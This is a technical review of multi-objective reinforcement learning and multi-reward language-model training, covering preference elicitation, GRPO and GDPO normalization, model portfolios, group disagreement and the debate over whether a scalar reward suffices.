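In *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024) tested when an agent should ask the user a limited number of questions. The agent also had a limited number of trials to learn about the options, and it was judged only on its final recommendation. The simulated users had two objectives and linear utilities.

| When the agent asks | How often it recommends the best option |
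|---|---|
| After all trials | 67.8% |
| Before all trials | 72.7% |
| At regular intervals | 75.1% |
| Never, because it knows the utility | 83.3% |

An agent that asks last spends many trials on options this user would never want. It did barely better than one that tried every option equally often (67.0%). An agent that asks first has to make up the options it asks about, but it can still use the answers to decide which options to study.

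At least when trials are expensive, this counts against the usual order in decision support, where the system computes everything before the user chooses. But the simulated users found imaginary options as easy to compare as real ones, so the experiment did not test the main argument for asking last, which is that people find real options easier to compare.

Reymond and colleagues also let the agent plan its questions. Before each step, it simulates many continuations, each with a randomly drawn user and set of options, and checks whether a question or another trial would help more. On 30 problems, planning raised the success rate to 78.4%, from 74.5% when the agent asked at regular intervals. The success rate with a known utility was 85.3%. The planning takes a lot of computation and becomes harder as options and objectives are added.

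### When the user can't compare two options

All these methods force the user to pick a winner. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let an expert who compares two recorded runs say that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Earlier methods commonly discarded pairs that the expert couldn't decide on. Drago and colleagues argue that an answer of "incomparable" is useful because it shows where the objectives conflict.

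They assume that the expert sees a separate utility for each objective and has a clear preference only when one run is better on all of them. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first run's advantage on each. Their model gives each answer a score:

first better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2

second better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2

equally good: α

incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score. The numbers α, β and γ describe how readily the expert gives the last two answers. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, the model predicts:

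| Advantage of the first run | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | First better | 88% |
| (3, −3) | Incomparable | 95% |
| (0, 0) | Equally good | 35% |

The model is less reliable when one run's advantage is much larger on one objective than on the other. With an advantage of (10, 1), the first run is better on both objectives, but at these settings the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 70%. A lower γ corrects this but makes the model less sensitive to real conflicts.

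Drago and colleagues prove that allowing the fourth answer makes learning harder. With a single utility, the fitting problem can be convex, so a search that keeps improving the fit can't get stuck at a poor solution. With two or more objectives, the problem is not convex for any model that behaves sensibly in cases like those in the table. The reason is roughly that (3, −3) and (−3, 3) should both produce "incomparable", but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), should produce "equally good".

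The method learns a vector of rewards, one for each objective. It doesn't determine how the expert would trade off the objectives, or whether the expert could. An ordinary multi-objective algorithm can then compute a set of policies, but someone still has to choose one. The designer also has to specify the number of objectives in advance.

### When the list of objectives is wrong

In the traffic example that Hayes and colleagues give for the review and adjust scenario, a map showed high pollution around a school, which the district's total had hidden. Suppose the system had found these three policies (the numbers are made up):

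| Policy | Average delay | Total pollution | Pollution near the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 103 | 5 |

With only the first two objectives, policies 1 and 2 look identical, and a system that removes duplicates may keep either one. Policy 1 dominates policy 3, so the users would never see policy 3, even though it is the best for the school. Once the designers add the third objective, they have to search again or go back to the policies they discarded, because rescoring only the ones they kept would miss policy 3.

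Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, help users notice missing objectives by looking for policies that score nearly the same but behave very differently. They record 50 runs of each policy and use a neural network to turn each run into three numbers that describe the agent's behaviour. They then compare neighbouring policies on the Pareto front and flag pairs whose behaviour differs far more than their scores.

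Mone and colleagues found that, in a version of Deep Sea Treasure with treasures on both sides, neighbouring policies on the Pareto front sometimes sent the submarine in opposite directions. If the left side were hostile territory, the front would not show which policies went there. They also examined 160 policies for a hopping robot. Most neighbours behaved alike, but in one flagged pair, one policy lunged forward abruptly while the other stayed upright and moved smoothly. For a running robot, they could hardly see the difference between the policies they had picked out.

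Users have to decide whether such a difference matters, because the method can't determine that. The method also compares only policies on the Pareto front, so it might show how policies 1 and 2 differ if the system kept both, but it would never bring back policy 3.

### What a fixed scalar reward could still do

Before the user answers, the designer doesn't know which outcomes to reward, and a fixed reward based on a guess would serve some users badly, as it would with unknown weights. After the user answers, the designer has an estimated utility function and can treat it as known. If that function is linear, a scalar reward works without loss, apart from errors in the estimate. If it is non-linear, the agent may still need to track running totals or choose randomly between policies. If the user picks a finished policy instead, no further training is needed.

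Errors in the estimated utility have a limited effect on a choice from a fixed set of policies. If every policy's estimated utility is within 0.3 of its true utility, the policy with the highest estimate is at most 0.6 worse than the best one. The difference can reach 0.6 when the estimate is 0.3 too high for the chosen policy and 0.3 too low for the best. This limit no longer holds if the designer uses the estimated utility to train new policies, because they may produce outcomes unlike any the user compared, and the estimate could be far off for those outcomes.

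Preferences can also change after the questions end. Zintgraf and colleagues treat contradictory answers as random mistakes, so their model gives old and new answers the same weight. GUTS could easily miss a late change, because it asks fewer questions once its two utility functions agree. Switching policies can also have costs. Hayes and colleagues point out that a government that changes its military purchasing plans may have to pay penalties and retrain personnel, and the value vectors of the old and new policies don't include these costs.

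In principle, a designer could write one fixed reward for the whole process of asking and acting. The agent's state would include the answers so far, its actions would include asking questions, and its reward would be the user's true utility minus a penalty for each question. The agent could never observe this reward directly, but it could train on simulated users. Reymond and colleagues' planner works in much this way. In one version, it scores each simulated continuation 1 if the agent finally recommends the best option and 0 otherwise.

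For this to work, the designer needs a good idea of which utility functions users might have and how they answer questions. The simulated users also have to care about what real users care about. If nobody has thought of measuring pollution near the school, no simulated user will object to it, and the agent won't learn to ask about it.

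## Language models trained on several rewards

After a language model has learned to write, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning to improve its responses to requests, called prompts. They want the responses to have several qualities, such as being helpful, harmless and short. Some of the scores for these qualities come from reward models, which are networks trained to predict human judgements, and others from simple rules such as a length limit.

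### The usual objective

Most developers multiply the scores by fixed weights and add them up. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, write the objective for a policy π in a form that amounts to

average of [w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_d r_d(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y is the response and r₁ to r_d are the scores. The last term is a penalty for drifting from a reference model π_ref, normally the model as it was before this training. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the responses have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

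The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(weighted score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) also uses this form. With β = 0.1, if one response scores 0.1 more than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by about 2.7.

### One response, scored once

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, treat training a language model on several rewards as a single-step problem, where the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the run then ends. Because the run's total scores are just the scores from that step, per-step utility (RSR) and average utility (ESR) are the same. A developer who knows the user's utility function can therefore apply it to each response's scores and use the result as the reward,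 even if the function is nonlinear.

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object that a weighted sum lets high helpfulness make up for a severe violation. Suppose dangerous instructions score 10 for helpfulness and −5 for harmlessness, while a safe partial answer scores 3 and 0. With weights of 1, the sums are 5 and 3, so training favours the dangerous response. But the developer could set the reward to −100 for any response with a negative harmlessness score and to the helpfulness score otherwise. The safe answer then wins by 3 to −100, and the reward is still a single number fixed in advance. The objection therefore counts against weighted sums but not against scalar rewards in general. (Bao and colleagues also point out that a single score can't reveal whether a model gave up safety or usefulness, which is a good reason to record the scores separately.)

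If a developer scores every turn of a long conversation, the utilities of the turns may not add up to the utility of the whole conversation. The developer can instead score the finished transcript and give one reward at the end. Because the model can reread what it has written, it already has much of the memory that an augmented state would otherwise supply.

### Average scores and the drift penalty

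A company that answers millions of requests may care only about average scores (SER). For a given prompt, a policy is a list of probabilities, one per response, and averaging two policies also averages their scores. Every point on the Pareto front therefore has the highest weighted sum of scores for some choice of weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) confirms this for randomized policies in general.

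Zhong and colleagues prove that weighted sums of the rewards reach the whole Pareto front for language models, assuming that the model can represent every distribution over responses. They treat the drift penalty of a mixture of two distributions as the average of the two original penalties. The penalty can be lower than that, but a lower penalty only helps the mixture, so the result still holds.

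The penalty also removes ties like the one between sites A and B, because it makes one policy the only best one for each choice of weights. Suppose response A scores (1, 0), response B scores (0, 1), and the reference model writes A 80% of the time. The developer wants the smaller of the two averages to be as high as possible, so A and B should be equally likely. With β = 0.1, training gives:

| Weight on the first score | How often the model writes A |
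|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% |
| 0.43 | 50% |
| 0.40 | 35% |

A weight of 0.43 therefore produces the policy the developer wants. As with the entropy bonus, the reward is fixed only in a loose sense. A weaker penalty makes the result more sensitive to the weight. With β = 0.01, lowering the weight from 0.50 to 0.48 cuts the share of A from 80% to 7%.

### Do fixed weights miss good policies?

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed weights provably miss the non-convex parts of the Pareto front, and Bao and colleagues say the same. Lu, Wang and colleagues cite the survey by Roijers and colleagues, but the failures it describes concern deterministic policies, whereas language models normally sample their words at random.

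They also argue that average scores depend on the network's parameters in a highly non-linear way. This is true, but it doesn't make the front non-convex. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and writes response A with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and response B otherwise. The probability of A follows an S-shaped curve as θ rises, but the average scores still lie on the straight line between A's scores and B's.

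The claim holds only if something else goes wrong. The network might be too limited to represent the necessary mixtures, or the developer might always take the model's most likely response, which makes the policy deterministic. Training might also stop before it reaches the best policy for the chosen reward weights. In tasks with many steps, a weighted sum can fail when the user's utility is non-linear in the total rewards from each run. Lu and Jiang doubt that the proof by Lu, Herman and Yu carries over to language models, because it relies on strong assumptions about randomness and numerical stability.

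Experiments can help separate these explanations. If model X beats model Y on every score, X also has the higher weighted sum under the weights used to train Y. Leaving the drift penalty aside, Y's training then didn't find the best policy for its reward, which is a failure of optimization. If a model does maximize its reward and the user still prefers another model, the reward doesn't express what the user wants.

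### Changing the weights during training

Lu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. One of their methods adjusts the reward weights during training, raising an objective's weight when learning it would change the model a lot and in a direction that also helps the others. They compared this method with three fixed settings, which gave accuracy a weight of 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4 and split the rest equally between brevity and clarity.

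| Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens (word pieces) | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.5 on accuracy | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, 0.25 on accuracy | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Adjusted during training | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

These figures are averages over the undominated versions of the model saved during each run. The adjusted weights did at least as well on every measure, which suggests that optimization failed in the other runs. During training, the weight on brevity fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy, which was harder to learn. With another training algorithm, though, the adjusted weights produced shorter and clearer responses but slightly lower accuracy than one of the fixed settings. The method also doesn't account for the user's preferences, and Lu, Wang and colleagues left out the drift penalty. On two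 other models, shorter responses always came with lower accuracy, and the gains were limited.

Their other method keeps the user's weights but multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is higher after the model has extended the Pareto front. This can't change the trade-off between objectives. The experiments in the table used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and gives each one an advantage:

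advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A factor common to all the rewards cancels out of this formula. Any gains from this method under standard GRPO, such as a rise in accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% in one setting, are therefore probably due to chance.

### When one score falls as others rise

Lu and Jiang tested ten ways of combining rewards, nine established and one their own, on three small models, using the same kinds of reward. In 19 of the 30 runs, accuracy fell clearly from its peak while another score improved. Eighteen of those runs used one of the two Qwen2.5 models, so the problem depends heavily on the model. When they trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on accuracy alone, its final accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 35.9% when they weighted all three rewards equally.

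Lower accuracy doesn't by itself show that training failed, because the weighted reward also favors brevity and clarity. In a summarization test, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. They became more faithful to the source but covered almost none of it. A four-token summary may well score highest under such a reward, and if it does, the problem is the reward itself.

To explain the declines, Lu and Jiang prove that in a small training step

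change in a score ≈ step size × covariance of that score with the total reward

where the covariance is taken over the model's own responses to each prompt. A score can therefore fall even when nothing prevents the model from improving on all of them. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and brevity 0.6:

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Total reward | Share at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 50% |
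| Short and wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 49% |
| Short and correct | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1% |

The best policy always gives the short, correct response. But that response is rare at first, and short, wrong responses become more likely relative to long, correct ones. If each step multiplies a response's probability by e^(step size × reward) and rescales, accuracy falls from 51% to about 34% before it climbs towards 100%. A developer who stopped training at the low point would see a trade-off between accuracy and brevity that doesn't exist. In practice the model might never generate the rare response, and Lu and Jiang's second theorem suggests that training can stall when the best response has little probability.

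The covariance doesn't fully explain the results, because accuracy in the maths experiments fell from its peak even though its covariance with the reward was almost never negative. Lu and Jiang's method raises the weight of an objective when its covariance falls below a target. At the highest target they tried, final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5% and the brevity score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. By then accuracy had 74% of the total weight, so part of the gain came from giving accuracy more weight.

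### Normalizing each reward separately

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) attribute some failures to the way GRPO normalizes a combined reward. Suppose a response earns one point for a correct answer and one for the correct format. If two responses have totals of 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the better response meets both goals. GDPO normalizes the rewards separately within the group before adding them, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. It then rescales the sums across the batch of prompts.

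This also changes how much each reward counts. Suppose that, of four responses, one is correct but long, two are short but wrong, and one is long and wrong. With equal weights, GRPO gives the correct response and the two short ones the same advantage. Before the final rescaling, GDPO gives the correct response an advantage of 0.63 and each short one 0.37, because correctness is rarer in this group. GDPO therefore doesn't maximize the weighted sum the developer wrote down. This may help if the scales of the rewards are arbitrary, since *Decomposer* (2026) notes that a reward that varies a lot can otherwise dominate, whatever the intended weights.

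Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. Averaged over five runs, GDPO achieved 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Dropping the division by the standard deviation instead of using GDPO left the model with no correctly formatted outputs. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, another small model scored 29.4% on a hard maths competition test under GDPO and 23.1% under GRPO, and it exceeded the limit less often under GDPO. GRPO was slightly more accurate on some easier tests with larger models. Later work has adopted GDPO, including *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

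Liu and colleagues also tried lowering the weight on length for a model with 7 billion parameters. Cutting it from 1 to 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on the competition test by no more than about one percentage point. A different reward had much more effect. It gave the point for length only when the answer was correct:

| Response | Ordinary sum | Length counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|
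| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |

The ordinary sum gives a short wrong answer the same reward as a long correct one. A non-linear scalar reward corrected this mistaken preference. With it, GDPO's accuracy on the competition test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight on length also had more predictable effects.

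### A few models for many users

Users differ in how they weigh the scores, and a developer can't train a model for each of them. One option is to train a single model that takes the weights as input. Zhong and colleagues inserted the weights into a small set of extra parameters in each layer and tested this with up to ten objectives. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (2024) instead trains a fixed number of policies that together cover as much of the Pareto front as possible.

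Kim and colleagues build a portfolio, a small set of models that contains a nearly best one for every set of weights. This is a coverage set with some tolerance for error. Their algorithm, PALM, has three stages:

1. It lays out a grid of candidate weights. One objective gets a weight of 1 and each of the others gets 0 or a value that grows by a constant factor, such as 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 or 1. The algorithm then rescales each set of weights to sum to one.
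2. It trains a model for a candidate only if the existing models might not be good enough there. Like Optimistic Linear Support, it works out from earlier results how much a new model could gain at most.
3. It removes models that the rest of the portfolio makes unnecessary.

The guarantee depends on two tolerances, μ for relative error and α for absolute error. For any weights, some model in the portfolio achieves at least a fraction 1 − 2μ of the best possible value, minus an amount that shrinks as the tolerances do. If there are d objectives, the portfolio has at most

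d × (2 + (6/μ) log(1/α))^(d−1)

models. This limit is very loose. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it is about 557 models for two objectives and 86 million for four. In the experiments, a handful was enough:

| Task | Rewards | Candidate weights | Models obtained | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer (general requests) | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

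For the safety and assistant tasks, Kim and colleagues adjusted how existing models generate text instead of training new ones. They compared each portfolio with one of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights, and measured the largest relative loss over a sample of test weights. PALM did as well or better in every comparison. PALM trained more models than it kept, but a version that started from an evenly spaced grid and used a similar amount of training generally did worse. The HelpSteer portfolio used four of 19 available rewards, and its results worsened only moderately when users could put weight on all 19.

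Evenly spaced weights can waste a place in the portfolio on a model that behaves much like another. Kim and colleagues asked three safety models whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The model with equal weights answered almost the same way as the one trained on the second reward alone. PALM had picked weights of 0.70 and 0.30, and the model with those weights gave a distinct answer. These tests measure losses in the model's objective, so they don't show whether users would be satisfied. Users also still have to find the model that suits them.

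### Groups that disagree

When people with different priorities label the training data, the reward reflects their disagreements. Zhong and colleagues show that if each labeller applies a different weighted sum of the objectives, training on the combined rewards optimizes the sum that uses the average of their weights, which may not match any individual labeller's weights.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, gave an early proof that training on one pooled reward must fail some groups. Their lower bound on a group's loss is higher the more its preferences differ from everyone else's and the smaller its share of the data. In one experiment, most simulated users wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A model trained on one pooled reward produced positive reviews but did not keep them short. Chakraborty and colleagues instead sort the preference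 comparisons into groups, fit a reward to each, and maximize the result for the worst-off group.

This result concerns a reward learned from pooled data, though they call it an impossibility result for a single reward. With a drift penalty, some fixed weighting of the group rewards has only one optimum, the policy that is best for the worst-off group. This holds for the same reason that a weight of 0.43 worked earlier, but the weighting is hard to find.

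Even average utility across users is hard to learn from comparisons. Suppose 60% of users value response A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher average utility, 0.70 against 0.36. If everyone reliably picks the response they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons, and training favours A. If users choose more randomly when they care less, the results partly reflect how strong their preferences are, and B can win.

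*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies this using a number β that measures how reliably users pick what they prefer (not the strength of the drift penalty). It defines distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that training achieves. In the example, choosing A gives a distortion of 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly β/2 when β is large. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in head-to-head votes, achieves this limit. Standard training on one fitted reward has a worst-case distortion of at least about β, and with a limit on drift it can grow exponentially in β.

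This loss occurs because the developer doesn't know every user's utilities. If the developer did, each response's average utility across users would be a fixed scalar reward, and maximizing it would give a distortion of 1.

A model that can distinguish between types of user can achieve a higher average utility than any model that treats all users alike. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that ignores the type has an average utility of 1/2, while a policy that gives each type its preferred response has an average utility of 1.

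Brodkey and colleagues' method learns such a policy from one comparison per user. It gives each listed group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, even when the groups overlap. Doubling the number of groups adds little to the data needed, but halving the size of the smallest group roughly doubles it. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

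Other recent methods are also meant to preserve disagreement. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) normalizes each reward against past rewards from users with similar preferences, so that the majority's preferences aren't the standard for everyone. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes fitting a small set of rewards so that the choices they imply, taken together, match the observed disagreement.

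Once group membership is part of the state, a single rule can again assign every response a scalar reward. But Brodkey and colleagues' method needs a list of groups in advance and data on who belongs to each. Personalization also can't settle a disagreement over a response that everyone has to share, such as the text of a public notice.

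## What a scalar reward can express, and the dispute over whether it is enough

Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. The hypothesis is that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward (quoted in Taha, *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*). Taken literally, this covers both the equal-parts customer and the delivery company with a limit on average harm.

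In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) suggest that intelligence, including perception, language and social skills, arises when an agent maximizes a reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger has to recognize good nuts, remember where it stored them and bluff about their location to prevent theft. AlphaZero, which received a reward only at the end of each game of Go, discovered new opening sequences. This claim is about the abilities an agent gains by pursuing a goal, whereas the reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can represent. An agent might become very capable by maximizing a reward that represents its user's goals badly.

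Two further statements in the paper started the dispute with researchers who study multiple objectives. Silver and colleagues write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and risk-averse or risk-seeking utilities. They also prefer one general problem to separate formulations for multiple objectives, risk and human feedback, because solving the general problem also solves the special cases. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) recall in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that Sutton went further, telling them after a talk they gave in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

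### Making a policy best and ranking every policy

In one sense, a reward expresses a goal if the policy the user wants is best under that reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that such a reward exists for any deterministic stationary policy, since the designer can reward the actions the policy prescribes.

They also work out which sets of policies can be exactly the best ones under some reward. The designer must be able to list the permitted actions for each state, and the set must contain every policy that keeps to the list. "Always go in the same direction" fails this test because a list that permits both left and right everywhere also permits zigzagging. So does the goal of playing rock, paper and scissors equally often, because any reward that makes this policy best also makes it best to play rock every time.

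*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had already found sets of acceptable policies that no reward based only on the latest step can single out. (Doina Precup and Satinder Singh co-wrote both this paper and *Reward is enough*.) *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) discusses an example from the 2021 paper with two states and two actions. The user wants the agent to take different actions in the two states, but doesn't mind which action goes with which state.

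Suppose the agent alternates between the two states. The two acceptable policies together take each action once in each state, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Under any scalar reward, the two pairs therefore have the same total return, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones.

Miura uses two rewards with a lower limit on each. The second action earns 1 on one reward and −1 on the other, and the first action earns nothing. The totals must be at least 2 and −8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the results are:

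| Action in the starting state | Action in the other state | Total on each reward | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0 and 0 | No |
| First | Second | 4.74 and −4.74 | Yes |
| Second | First | 5.26 and −5.26 | Yes |
| Second | Second | 10 and −10 | No |

A large enough set of rewards, each with a limit, can separate any acceptable deterministic policies from unacceptable ones, provided the two kinds differ in how often they take some action in some state. But limits cannot allow two options while ruling out a random choice between them. Suppose a buyer would accept site A or site B but not a coin flip between them. The flip's average on any reward is halfway between those of the two sites, so it meets every limit that both sites meet.

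Adding memory also solves the two-state example. If the state includes the agent's last action, a reward of 1 each time the agent changes its action makes the two acceptable policies, and no others, the best. Abel, Dabney and colleagues restricted their study to rewards on a given set of states, and left open whether the state should change when the reward depends on history.

In a stricter sense, a reward expresses a user's preferences only if it ranks all policies as the user does. Skalse and Abate prefer this meaning because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex problem. Suppose a joint site yields (6, 6). Equal weights rank it first, and it is also the best choice for the equal-parts customer. But if the agent never discovers that site and must choose between site A, which yields (10, 0), and a small site that yields (4, 4), equal weights score A higher, and the customer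 gets nothing useful. An imperfect ranking is still often enough for a designer, since training compares only a small fraction of all policies.

### Why only weighted sums give the right ranking

Skalse and Abate consider a user who ranks policies by any rule based on their average outcomes on several objectives. They prove that if some scalar reward gives the same ranking, then a weighted sum of the objectives does too. The proof assumes that the scalar problem has the same states, actions, probabilities and discount factor as the original.

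The mining example shows why. Let the company also have the option of staying idle, which yields (0, 0) and earns a reward of 0. The designer pays the agent a for choosing site A, b for site B and c for the joint site that yields (4, 4). An agent that picks A 40% of the time, B 40% of the time and otherwise stays idle also averages (4, 4). A user who looks only at averages is indifferent between this mixture and the joint site, so their scalar returns must be equal:

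c = 0.4a + 0.4b

The joint site would earn exactly this reward if the designer gave a/10 for each kilo of the first mineral and b/10 for each kilo of the second. Because the user is indifferent, the designer can freely choose only these two rates, rather than three separate rewards.

The general proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The scalar return and the value on each objective are all weighted sums of these frequencies. If a change in the frequencies leaves every objective the same, the user is indifferent to it, so it must leave the scalar return the same. The scalar return can therefore depend on the frequencies only through the objectives. Since it is also linear in the frequencies, it must be a weighted sum of the objectives plus a constant. The weights can be zero or negative, because the theorem doesn't assume that more of an objective is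 better.

A scalar reward usually can't rank policies by their worst objective or by how many objectives reach a threshold. Suppose the user counts how many of the two minerals reach an average of 3 kilos. An agent that picks site A with probability p and site B otherwise averages 10p kilos of one mineral and 10(1 − p) kilos of the other. Both minerals reach the threshold when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, and only one does outside that range. But the scalar return follows a straight line as p rises, so it can't be higher in the middle than at both ends. Ranking by the worst objective has the same problem, because the smaller of the two averages is highest at p = 0.5.

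A scalar reward can still express these preferences in some cases. If the second mineral is always more plentiful than the first, a reward for the first alone ranks policies by their worst objective. A scalar reward is also enough when every policy meets the threshold or none does. Skalse and Abate derive similar results for constraints and strict priorities.

Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one that John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about groups of people. Suppose each member ranks lotteries by expected utility, the group does too, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In reinforcement learning, the objectives correspond to the members and the policies to the lotteries. They needed a new proof because Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and considered every possible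 lottery over them. An agent can have infinitely many possible histories, and its policies produce only some of the lotteries over those histories.

### What memory changes

The theorem assumes that the user judges average outcomes. If the equal-parts customer instead judges each run separately, and a run consists of a single choice of site, the designer can set the reward to 4 for the joint site and 0 for any other choice. This reward ranks every policy by its average utility, although it isn't a weighted sum of the minerals. The argument about the 40% mixture no longer applies, because this customer values the joint site at 4 and the mixture at 0.

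When a run has many steps, the designer can add running totals to the state and use the earlier conversion. If the objectives have different discount factors, the state must include the time. Both additions violate the theorem's requirement that the states stay the same.

For a user who does judge averages, memory doesn't help. The theorem holds for any set of states, including one that already contains the running totals, so it also applies to the problem with memory added. The obstacle is that such a user can prefer a mixture of policies to every policy in it, and no expected sum of rewards can reproduce that preference. Skalse and Abate's informal explanation is therefore misleading. They suggest that a goal such as maximizing the worst objective may be impossible to express because the best action can depend on past rewards, but memory would solve that problem.

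Many people would prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model such preferences with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the reward grows, such as a logarithm. Skalse and Abate also prove that no reward on the same states can give every run a total equal to such a utility of its original total. The designer can only rescale the totals or add a constant.

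This result assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5 and requires the new reward to work for every sequence of states and actions. With a discount factor of exactly 0.5, a reward of 1 is worth 1 on the first step, 1/2 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and so on. By choosing on which steps to collect it, an agent can reach any total from 0 to 2, just as binary digits can represent any number in that range. There are therefore no gaps between totals that would let the designer rescale them nonlinearly.

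Skalse and Abate mention an exception for tree-shaped environments. Each state in a tree can be reached in only one way, so it identifies the whole history, and the designer can reward the final states however they like. Skalse and Abate object that this takes detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward wouldn't carry over to another one. The objection is reasonable if the designer has to label every branch by hand. But if the state includes running totals, the designer needs only the utility formula, and the same rule works in any environment.

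This also reconciles the theorem with Silver and colleagues' statement that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities. Their definitions allow both the agent's actions and the environment that produces the reward to depend on the entire history. Under those definitions, the statement is correct for utilities of single runs, but it doesn't extend to every utility of averages, however much history the agent remembers.

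An earlier abstract with the same results, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, presents them as a disproof of Sutton's hypothesis. This overstates the result about risk, because Sutton's wording doesn't require the reward to depend only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues take the more useful approach of working out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

Some goals depend on what the agent could do rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example "You should always be able to return to the start." In a known building, a designer can penalize entering any room with no way back, but those rooms would be different in another building, so no single ordinary reward works in all environments. Splitting the reward into a vector wouldn't solve this, because each entry would have the same problem. Skalse and Abate suggest that the agent could separately learn how easily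 it can get back from each state and use that estimate to calculate its reward.

### Comparing ways to state a goal

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating a goal. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

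For average utility (ESR), a single scalar reward with a suitable non-linear function of its total can produce any ranking that several objectives can. Suppose both minerals come in whole kilos and every run yields fewer than a thousand of each. The designer can record each kilo of the first as 1 and each kilo of the second as 0.001. A total of 5.003 then means 5 kilos of the first and 3 of the second, and a function can recover both amounts and return the smaller. Subramani and colleagues prove the general result in a similar way and point out that it depends on unlimited numerical precision. In practice, it is much more sensible to keep the objectives separate.

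For the utility of the average (SER), adding objectives lets the designer express more. With enough of them, the designer can tell apart any two stationary policies that behave differently in states they visit. But Subramani and colleagues' construction needs one reward for every combination of state, action and next state, or 400 rewards in a problem with 10 states and 4 actions.

Each of the following approaches leaves out some rankings:

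| How the designer states the goal | A ranking that this approach can't produce |
|---|---|
| Discounted sum of a scalar reward | One where the tiniest change in a policy makes a large difference |
| Long-run average reward per step | One where only the first few steps matter |
| Linear temporal logic | A strict order of three deterministic policies when nothing is random |
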